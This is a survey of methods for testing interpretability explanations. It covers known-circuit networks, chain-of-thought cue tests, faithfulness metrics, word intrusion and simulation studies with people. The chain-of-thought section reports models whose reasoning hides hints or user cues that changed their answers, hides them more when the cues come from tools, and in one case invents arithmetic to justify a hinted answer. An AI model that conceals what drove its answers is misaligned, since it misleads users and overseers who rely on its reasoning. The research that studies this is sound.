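When researchers plant a shortcut, they know only which words matter. To test explanations of a model's internal parts, other researchers build networks whose whole computation they know. Such an explanation is usually a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task.

Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, so its developers know what each component of the network does. However, these weights look very different from those that ordinary training produces. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes how the developers of InterpBench, a later collection of networks, address this problem by training a new transformer to match the compiled one part by part and penalising any contribution from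 parts outside the intended circuit. The new transformer's weights are more like those from ordinary training, but it should still run the program.

When a network's circuit is known, researchers can calculate precision and recall for the connections that a method returns. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, includes a network with a known circuit because the benchmark's usual faithfulness scores are "fuzzy". The network completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It has six layers and is tiny by current standards, but it took 70 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor.

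The 2026 study on language model agents extends the idea to explanations in words. Agents have to explain what 163 labelled components do across 84 circuits. The source program supplies the correct answers, which do not exist for the latents of an ordinary model. Because the programs vary, an agent is also less likely to be repeating what it has read about a famous circuit.

Such networks are hard to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench's collection, but only eight succeeded. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. The surviving networks may be unusually easy to explain, since training could reproduce their programs while keeping the intended structure.

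### Cues that change a model's answer

Current language models can write their own explanations. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and many people read it as an account of how the model reached that answer. Researchers test whether that account is accurate by adding a cue to the prompt. If the cue changes the answer, they know one cause of the new answer and can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

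Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin's team reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for the wrong answer.

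Later models are trained to reason at length before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. One model correctly answered "Mississippian", but switched to "Hohokam" when the prompt added that a Stanford professor thought that was the answer. A second model then judged whether the chain of thought described the professor's influence on the answer, and merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

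DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks the reasoning training. R1's rate was lower for other cues, at 34% for a long argument in favour of one option, 25% for a black square beside it, and near zero when the user asked "Are you sure?" Cues typically changed 10% to 30% of answers, but 1% to 5% changed without any cue, so the cue may have had no effect in a few of the apparent failures.

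In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger comparison of 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among the answers that changed, models acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The rates also depend on how acknowledgments are classified, because three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

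A model can also name a cue without saying that it acted on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, therefore looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer. They asked 15 models about contested matters, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's views. They counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without this evidence. Their measure of hidden influence is

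unverbalized adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalized commitment rate)

The verbalized commitment rate is the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning states the decision. If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary described them. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Most earlier tests put the cue in the user's message, so they probably overestimate how much a model will disclose when it works with tools.

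### Why passing the cue test proves little

The cue test can expose a bad explanation, but passing it does not prove that an explanation is good. A model may have added the remark about the professor to its chain of thought after other considerations had settled the answer. Even if the professor did change the answer, the test cannot verify the other reasons in the text, because the researchers know only the cause they inserted. A developer could also train a model to mention cues such as professors and black squares without making its other explanations more faithful.

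Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since a chain of thought may leave out the cue but describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, none of which mentioned the cue in more than about 20% of cases, and then examined the failures in several ways.

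One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to them. Another test drew repeated samples and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the cue. With the professor cue and 16 samples, this chance was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For cues hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, drawing more samples hardly raised it.

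The most informative check separates two routes by which the cue can act. Let x be the question without the cue, c the reasoning the model writes for it, and c_h the reasoning it writes when the cue is present. The effect that passes through the reasoning is

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

where p is the probability of the answer that the cue suggests. The question contains no cue in either term, so any difference must come from the reasoning text. With the professor cue, the effect was clearly above zero for all three models, even though the researchers used only reasoning that did not mention the cue.

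This result shows that the reasoning at least sometimes influences the decision, but that does not make it a good explanation. Reasoning that gives archaeological grounds for "Hohokam" can push the model towards that answer even if it omits that the professor's opinion prompted the argument. That omission would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model defers to authority.

Some explanations that omit the cue also contain false reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. Failing the cue test proves that an explanation omits a cause that mattered, but deciding whether the rest is false requires further evidence.

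### Diagnosticity: testing the measures themselves

Researchers can also use partly known answers to compare measures of faithfulness. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a measure F as

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Here u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. For v, they gave every word a random score, which cannot reflect the model except by luck. For u, they used LIME, gradients, integrated gradients or the change in probability after removing each word. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of data set and model, and counted how often each measure preferred u. These are the averages over three data sets, for BERT and for a convolutional network (CNN), an older design that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time:

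| Measure | BERT | CNN | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: does the probability rise as more important words are added? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between a word's score and the probability without it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
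| Does removing the top word change the decision? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last measure does badly because removing one word seldom changes a decision. Both explanations then get the same score, and a tie counts as a miss. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and took little compute. Even so, these two measures ranked random scores above a real explanation in roughly a quarter of cases.

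The method assumes that u is better than v. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption is wrong with probability below ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε. But nobody can determine ε without a trustworthy measure of faithfulness. The comparison may also favour deletion scores, on which LIME and word removal have an advantage. A measure that distinguishes LIME from random numbers may still fail to show which of two serious methods is better. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) nevertheless used diagnosticity to compare newer versions of the deletion scores.

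For explanations in words, random text would be too easy to reject. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead give two copies of a model different false beliefs. One copy learns that Berlin is the capital of France, the other that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer "No", but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. Causal diagnosticity is the share of N such pairs that a measure ranks correctly:

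D(F) = (1/N) × Σ 1[F(e_A, A) > F(e_B, A)]

A is the first copy, e_A is the explanation that matches its belief, e_B matches the other copy's belief, and 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Guessing would give 0.5. The researchers tested two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks. Some of the results:

| Measure | Fact-checking: Qwen | Fact-checking: Gemma | Multi-step questions: Qwen | Multi-step questions: Gemma |
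|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| Compare SHAP values for answer and reasoning | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
| Insert a word and see if the explanation mentions it | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No measure beat guessing on every task with both models, and on multi-step questions none was significantly better than guessing. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked very well for one model but did worse than guessing for the other. The zeros in the last row are again due to ties. That measure, which is related to the cue test, can only pass or fail an explanation, and it gave both members of each pair the same result. Replacing the reasoning with dots would also have scored just 0.008 on fact-checking with Qwen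 if the researchers had recorded only whether the answer changed rather than how much its probability changed.

The scores are meaningful only if the copies hold the false beliefs. In the main experiments, the researchers stated each belief in the prompt, then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but less than half the time in a task about analogies. Poor scores on the analogy task may therefore be due to failed edits, but failed edits are less likely to explain the fact-checking results.

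### From planted cases to ordinary models

With all of these designs, success on a planted case may not carry over to normal data, because an invented token that always determines the label is a much cleaner signal than anything in a normal data set. Results do not even transfer reliably between planted cases. For the LSTM on full-length film reviews, gradient × input found a single planted token every time, but its precision dropped to 0.35 when the token mattered only when another token was also present.

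Tests on ordinary models do not always agree with tests that use planted tokens. In the Recursive ROAR experiments on full-length film reviews, integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient for RoBERTa. With planted tokens in the same kind of review, the plain gradient did at least as well as integrated gradients for BERT under all three rules. The models and settings differed, but a developer could choose a different method depending on which test they consulted.

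Failure on a planted case is more informative. If a method misses a token that alone decides the label, we have little reason to trust it to find a subtler cause in the same kind of model. Planted shortcuts also resemble some real ones. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer who suspects a shortcut like this has good reason to avoid a method that fails on ordered pairs, though the failure may come from one setting of the method, as with the all-zero baseline.

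It is less clear that failures on the cue test carry over to harder tasks. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but a hard problem may force it to work through the steps in its text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model that doesn't mention a simple cue may therefore still give a usable account of a long calculation. For circuits, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines both InterpBench's networks, whose circuits are known by construction, and tasks in GPT-2 small. The reference circuits for GPT-2 come from earlier research, so if a method disagrees with one of them, the reference may be wrong.

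## The word intrusion test with human judges

In the word intrusion test, researchers plant a known answer in the explanation itself, rather than in the training data, the network or the prompt as in other tests with planted answers. They take a list of words from a model, add one that does not belong and ask people to find it. If the original words share a theme, most people should succeed.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced the word intrusion test in *Reading Tea Leaves* to evaluate topic models. A topic model analyses a large collection of documents and produces a set of topics, each of which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. The model treats each document as a mixture of topics, so an article about the cinema business might be partly about film and partly about commerce.

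Topic models are trained without labelled topics, and there is no correct list to compare their topics with. Researchers had usually measured how well a model predicted unseen documents, and printed a few topics as examples. Chang and colleagues objected that predictive accuracy does not measure the quality of the topics themselves, although people use topics to explore and summarise collections.

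### Procedure and model precision

A question in the original test takes four steps to prepare:

1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Pick an intruder at random from the words that are improbable in this topic but probable in another one.
3. Shuffle the six words.
4. Ask several people which word does not belong.

The intruder is a word that is improbable in the topic, so it is unlikely to share the topic's theme. It must be probable in another topic because people might otherwise reject it just for being rare. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people readily pick "apple". The set "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" has no theme, so Chang and colleagues, who give both examples, expect people to guess.

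The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of judges who find the intruder:

MP = (1/S) × Σ 1[iₛ = ω]

S is the number of judges, iₛ is the word that judge s picks, ω is the intruder, and 1[…] is 1 if iₛ and ω match and 0 otherwise. If the intruder is "apple" and seven of eight judges pick it, the model precision is 7/8 = 0.875. Judges who guessed would average 1/6, or about 0.17, and five or more of eight guessing judges would be right about 0.5% of the time.

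In one real topic, the five top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it came from the topic. At most one judge could have found the real intruder, so the model precision was 0.125 or 0. The judges' answer was sensible, but it counts as wrong because the score measures whether people agree with the model.

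### Human judgement and prediction of unseen text

Chang and colleagues used 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. They removed proper nouns because the questions in early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. On each collection they trained three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics: LDA (latent Dirichlet allocation), the older pLSI (probabilistic latent semantic indexing) and CTM (correlated topic model), which allows some topics to occur together more often than others. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, answered the questions in sets of ten. Eight people answered each set, and each was paid 7 to 15 cents per set.

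Chang and colleagues compared the judges' answers with held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the words of documents it was not trained on. CTM usually predicted these documents best, but its topics did worst with the judges, while LDA's did best in most cases. Within each kind of model, versions with higher likelihood also tended to have lower model precision. They suggest that topics become too fine-grained to be useful to people as their number grows.

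The researchers themselves raise another possible explanation for CTM's poor result. If two topics are closely related, an intruder from one may nearly fit the other, which makes the question harder even though the topic is no less coherent. The same may happen when a model has 150 topics instead of 50. The experiment therefore shows that likelihood is a poor guide to how well people will do on the test, but it is weaker evidence that better prediction makes topics less coherent. As Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) recount in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, the field then moved from likelihood to formulas intended to imitate human judgement.

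### Topic intrusion

A companion test checks how the model assigns topics to documents. Judges read the title and first few sentences of a document and see four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics that the model considers most prominent in the document, and the fourth is an intruder that it considers improbable there. The score is the topic log odds:

TLO = (1/S) × Σ [log θ(intruder) − log θ(choice of judge s)]

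Here θ is the share of the document that the model assigns to a topic. Suppose the model assigns 1% of an article to the intruder, and two of eight judges instead pick a topic with a 20% share. Each mistake contributes log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0, and the six correct answers contribute 0, so the score is −6.0/8 = −0.75. The maximum score is 0, and a mistake lowers the score more when the chosen topic has a larger share.

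Wikipedia's article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high because its subject is specific. The article "Book" scored low because it covers history, science and commerce, and the judges' choices differed from the model's. Higher likelihood did not improve this score either. For LDA and pLSI, the score stayed nearly constant as the number of topics grew, and for CTM it fell as likelihood rose.

### From topics to embedding dimensions

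Each dimension of a word embedding ranks every word in the vocabulary by value rather than probability, so researchers can take its top words in the same way. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), which followed a 2012 study by Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, showed judges the four highest words on a dimension and one intruder. The intruder ranked in the bottom half on that dimension but in the top 10% on another.

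In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used this version on a larger scale. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder, a forerunner of the ones that now produce latents, on two sets of embeddings, GloVe and word2vec. It turns each word's 300 numbers into 1,000, only a few of which are active for any one word. The researchers sampled 300 of the 1,000 dimensions and asked three Mechanical Turk workers about each. They took the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three workers disagreed. They did the same for the sparse method from the 2015 paper and for the original dimensions, collecting 5,400 judgements in all.

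| Embeddings | Intruder found | At least two judges agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 22.97% | 76% | 22% |
| GloVe, 2015 method | 28.18% | 74% | 21% |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68.35% | 83% | 47% |
| word2vec, original | 26.08% | 77% | 18% |
| word2vec, 2015 method | 41.75% | 79% | 28% |
| word2vec, SPINE | 74.83% | 91% | 48% |

Guessing would find the intruder among five words 20% of the time, so the original dimensions did little better than chance. SPINE's advantage is large, but Subramanian and colleagues had tuned its settings using a formula for coherence, which is close to what the test measures.

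Three people guessing at random would all agree only 4% of the time, and at least two would agree 52% of the time. The judges agreed far more often than that even on the original GloVe dimensions, where most of the answers they agreed on were wrong. People evidently don't guess at random when a list has no theme. They may notice that one word is more unusual or emotive than the others. High agreement is therefore evidence that a dimension is coherent only if the judges also find the intruder.

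In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), three annotators found intruders more often for independent components than for the original word2vec dimensions. Independent components are new dimensions computed to be as statistically independent as possible. Usually only the words at one end of a component shared a theme, so a test that uses only the highest values can miss a theme among the lowest ones.

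SPINE scored much lower in a later study. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, trained it on French news and compared it with their own method, SINr-NR, which builds dimensions from groups of words that often occur together. They sampled 200 dimensions and showed the top three words of each with one intruder. The judges were 19 master's students in NLP, who could also answer that they hesitated between two words or that every word seemed to fit.

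| Answer | SPINE | SINr-NR |
|---|---|---|
| Chose one word, correctly | 36% | 35% |
| Chose one word, wrongly | 14% | 12% |
| Hesitated between two words, one of them the intruder | 20% | 25% |
| Hesitated between two words, neither the intruder | 10% | 11% |
| Found all the words consistent | 1% | 2% |
| Found no consistency | 19% | 15% |

Prouteau and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to their vocabulary of 323,000 words, compared with 15,000 in the English experiment. The additional answer options probably lowered the scores too. When the students chose a single word, they were right 72% of the time for SPINE and 74% for SINr-NR, close to SPINE's English results. The comparison is rough, because the students could avoid the hardest questions, but it suggests that much of the drop came from letting them hesitate. Prouteau and colleagues also count hesitations as successes and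 compare the resulting 62% for SINr-NR with the 26% for word2vec. This scoring is too generous, because any two of the four words would include the intruder half the time by chance.

### Why the test became a standard

Madsen and colleagues consider vocabulary explanations one of the few areas of NLP interpretability with a well-established human-grounded test. Prouteau and colleagues call word intrusion the de facto evaluation of interpretability for embeddings.

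In the word intrusion test, the word that researchers insert serves as the gold label, so they can score judges without knowing what the dimension means, or whether it means anything. By contrast, when people rate a word list from 1 to 3, nobody can say whether a rating of 2 is correct. The test also has a chance baseline, which most human ratings of explanations lack. With five words, a score of 20% is no better than guessing.

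The test is also easy to run. Judges need to know the words but nothing about neural networks, and a session is short. Hoyle and colleagues paid $3 for a survey that took a median of eight or nine minutes. Many researchers now save money by using formulas or language models instead of human judges. Madsen and colleagues object that this largely invalidates the test, since its purpose is to find out what people understand.

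*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticises the test for its cost and for giving only a yes-or-no result for each dimension. The second criticism applies to a majority vote, but not to model precision, which has nine possible values with eight judges. A higher value still means only that more judges found the intruder. The theme may be clearer, or the intruder may be more obvious.

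### What a high score leaves open

A high score shows that the top words have something in common that the intruder lacks, but not that the model uses the dimension in the way the words suggest. Suppose the film review classifier has a dimension whose top words are "suspense", "drama" and "comedy". Judges would easily spot an intruder such as "kitchen". If a developer then changed the classifier's later layers so that they no longer used this dimension, the word list and the score would stay the same. The test therefore provides evidence of human-groundedness but little evidence of functional-groundedness.

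A change that doesn't affect the classifier's predictions can also alter the score. Madsen and colleagues describe a method that rotates an embedding space so that its dimensions align better with recognisable concepts. Rotation loses no information, and a developer could reverse it in the next layer to keep every prediction the same. But each dimension would have different top words, and judges might find many more intruders. Subramanian and colleagues make a related point about GloVe and word2vec, whose original dimensions did so badly. These embeddings still place words with similar meanings close together, but individual dimensions don't represent those meanings.

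Subramanian and colleagues justify the test by arguing that a classifier's last layer gives each dimension a weight, so people have to understand the dimensions with large weights to explain a prediction. This is a good reason to want coherent dimensions, but someone still has to measure the weights. The test also uses only the top four words from a vocabulary of 15,000, and words with more moderate values on the dimension may be quite different.

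Judges do not have to name the theme, so they can find the intruder with the wrong theme in mind or with none. In one of the French questions, the top words were the nouns for "network", "channel" and "group", and the intruder was the verb "to trigger". A student could have found it from the grammar alone. Chang and colleagues told their judges to consider what the words meant, not their grammar or spelling, but nobody can check whether judges follow such an instruction.

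Hoyle and colleagues report a clear case in which people found the intruder without an obvious theme to guide them. One topic from the *New York Times* consisted of financial abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". People rated its words 1.6 out of 3 for relatedness, yet 77% found the intruder. Many of them may have noticed only that one word was not an abbreviation. The opposite happened with a topic from death notices. People rated its words, which included "condolences", "mourns" and "heartfelt", 2.6 for relatedness, but only 23% found the intruder. Its top words also included "board_of_directors", which may have misled people as "taxis" did.

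*Word Equations* (2020) comes closer to testing the name of a theme. Its method labels every dimension, and judges answered intrusion questions with and without the label as a hint. They did significantly better with it (p = 0.040), so the labels conveyed something about the words. A third condition, in which judges saw the label of a different dimension, would strengthen the comparison. If a wrong label helped as much as the right one, the benefit would not come from the label's meaning.

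### Intrusion as forward simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify the intrusion test as a kind of forward simulation. In their reading, judges who can find the difference between the model's true output and a corrupted version show that they have understood what the true output is.

This fits topic models fairly well, since a topic's word probabilities are part of the model's output. But in ordinary forward simulation, people receive an explanation and a new input and predict the output. Judges in the word intrusion test receive no input, and the word list serves as both the explanation and the output. Topic intrusion is closer to the usual design because judges receive a document as the input and word lists as the explanation, then predict which topic the model assigned a low probability for that document.

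For embeddings, the prediction is more limited. A judge who picks out "kitchen" has correctly inferred from the other words that it has a low value on a dimension where "suspense" and "drama" have high ones. But that value is a single number in the model's embedding table, while the classifier outputs a label for a whole review. Someone who answers every intrusion question correctly may still be unable to predict any of those labels.

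### Objections from topic-model research

Researchers who study topic models have used the test longest and criticised it most, partly for how people carry it out. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that a study needs at least 15 judges per topic for a 90% chance of detecting realistic differences between models, so the eight in the original study were too few. With enough judges, they compared LDA with two neural topic models. The average scores were all between 0.7 and 0.8. D-VAE, one of the neural models, did better on intrusion, while LDA did better when judges rated the same topics. Both tasks are supposed to measure coherence, so at least one of them must also measure something else.

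Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. Judges said they were familiar with the words over 90% of the time for LDA and the other neural model, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE, which has a topic about parts of warships. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's intrusion score rose substantially. A low score can therefore mean that the judges lack knowledge that the model's intended users have. Asking about familiarity is a simple way to detect this problem, and it removes the need to delete names from the data, which Chang and colleagues did.

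People can also miss the intruder when all the words are familiar. LDA found a topic with the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market", "kitchen" and "broker", and only 23% of people found the intruder, not much more than the 17% expected from guessing. The words come from property listings in the *New York Times*. A reader of the newspaper would probably recognise them, but "taxes" and "bedroom" have no obvious connection outside that context. Lists of similar things, such as animals or film genres, do well on the test, but a topic can fail if its words belong together only in a particular kind of document.

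The choice of intruder also affects the scores. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, tested six kinds of topic model on articles from philosophy of science journals, with 330 intrusion questions and five judges for each. They matched the intruder's frequency to that of the top words so that rarity would not give it away. Judges still did worse when the intruder's meaning was closer to the topic's, but the correlation was only −0.145, and correcting for it did not change the ranking of the models for this collection.

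A more basic limitation is that each question concerns a single topic, so a model that found the same coherent topic fifty times would get an excellent score. Prouteau and colleagues therefore designed a second test, topic word mixing, in which judges see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. The two tests ranked the models differently. Top2Vec came last on intrusion (69% of answers correct) but first on mixing. BERTopic came first on intrusion (90%) but was among the weaker models on mixing. Judges agreed much less on mixing (kappa 0.27) than on intrusion (0.69), partly because the researchers had deliberately mixed the most similar topics.

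Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, object that the standard tests differ greatly from how people use topics in practice. Hoyle and colleagues agree. Analysts use topic models to find and name categories in documents they know well, and they rarely need to look for an odd word. Hoyle and colleagues argue that there is no generic collection of documents and no generic analyst, so researchers should decide whose understanding matters before they recruit judges. The philosophy of science study partly does this by using philosophy students trained in the subject. These judges agreed well with one another, which suggests that the test also works in a specialised field. But judges for such studies are harder to recruit, and the test loses one of its main advantages, that almost anyone can be a judge.

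## Tests that ask people to predict or choose a model

In the word intrusion test, judges can find the intruder without learning what the model does with any text. Two other human-grounded designs are more closely tied to the model's behaviour. In model choice, people compare explanations from two classifiers and pick the classifier they expect to work better. In forward simulation, they predict what a model will output. Neither design needs a gold label for the explanation, because researchers can check people's choices against the classifiers' measured accuracy and their predictions against the model's actual output.

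### Choosing between two classifiers

The model-choice experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the LIME paper, used two classifiers that sort messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained the first on the original messages, whose headers and author names often give away the group, and the second on a version with many of these clues removed. On further messages from the same groups, which is the usual test, the first classifier was 94.0% accurate and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the two subjects, which lack the clues, the first was 57.3% accurate and the second 69.0%, so anyone who relied on the usual test would have chosen the wrong classifier.

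Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They saw six documents, with up to six highlighted words from each classifier side by side, and picked the classifier they thought would do best in the real world.

Some participants saw randomly chosen documents, while others saw documents selected by an algorithm called submodular pick. The algorithm first computes how important each word is across all the LIME explanations. It then adds one document at a time, always choosing the one whose explanation includes new words with the highest total importance. Madsen and colleagues report that 89% of participants chose the better classifier with the selected documents, compared with 75% with random ones.

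Both groups saw LIME explanations, so the 14-point difference measures the benefit of selecting documents well. Both groups also did better than the 50% expected from guessing, which is evidence that the explanations themselves helped. Explanations from the simpler greedy word-removal method also led most people to the right choice, although LIME did better.

The planted flaw was easy to see because names and pieces of message headers have no obvious connection with religion. The same participants might well have preferred a classifier that relied on words that look relevant but don't work on new texts. Model choice therefore tests whether explanations reveal faults that people can recognise.

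In a follow-up, workers marked words that the flawed classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, which took each worker an average of 3.6 minutes, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a choice between two options, because the explanations helped people repair a model.

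Another experiment in the paper used an image classifier that had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Twenty-seven graduate students judged the classifier before and after seeing explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some students may have thought of the snow just because they looked again.

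### Predicting the output before and after explanations

Forward simulation is easy to do badly. A LIME explanation normally includes the predicted probability, so participants can read off the answer. If the model is usually right, they can also succeed by labelling the text themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids both problems:

1. Participants study 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
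2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the 16 inputs from the first step again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Participants predict the model's output on inputs that none of the explanations cover. The model is wrong on half of these inputs, so someone who always gives the correct label scores 50%.

Their second test, counterfactual simulation, starts with an input and the model's output for it. Participants predict the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

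Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified short film reviews and records of people's incomes. The study tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence nearly guarantees the model's prediction. The prototype method shows the model's most similar stored example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The fifth combined the other four.

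The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The first two result columns split the predictions by data set, and the last two split the same predictions by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
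| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on income records and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. No method clearly helped with film reviews, but the intervals are so wide that the tests could have missed a real gain of five or even ten points.

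One test item shows how an explanation can be relevant but unhelpful. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. Anchor's explanation of the original rating was the single word "bittersweet", which gives no information about texts without it. LIME gave only tiny weights to the words that changed. After seeing explanations, 7 of 13 participants predicted the new rating correctly, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

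The forward test also relied on memory. Participants could not look back at the explained examples while predicting, and some struggled to remember what they had learned. This may be why prototypes seemed to help only in the counterfactual test, where the explanation was next to the question.

### When people can predict a model but not correct it

Forward simulation is a useful test only if people who can predict a model also use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, so the results concern tabular data, not text.

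The model used either two features of an apartment or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw only its prediction. In the main experiments, all four versions made practically the same predictions. Participants first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the guess and p the participant's own estimate, the two main measures are

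simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − p|

As expected, participants predicted the output of the two-feature model with visible coefficients best. But they did not follow it more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, although they would have made better estimates by following it.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients had the information to notice this, yet they corrected the prediction less than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In their fourth experiment, a note saying the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference, which supports this explanation. Someone can therefore do well in forward simulation and still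 miss the model's mistakes.

### Explanations that give away the answer

When a language model writes the explanation, people may be able to predict its output just because the explanation states it. If the explanation for the comedy's rating is "this is a positive review", people will predict "positive" without learning why the model chose it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage and propose a score, LAS, that corrects for it.

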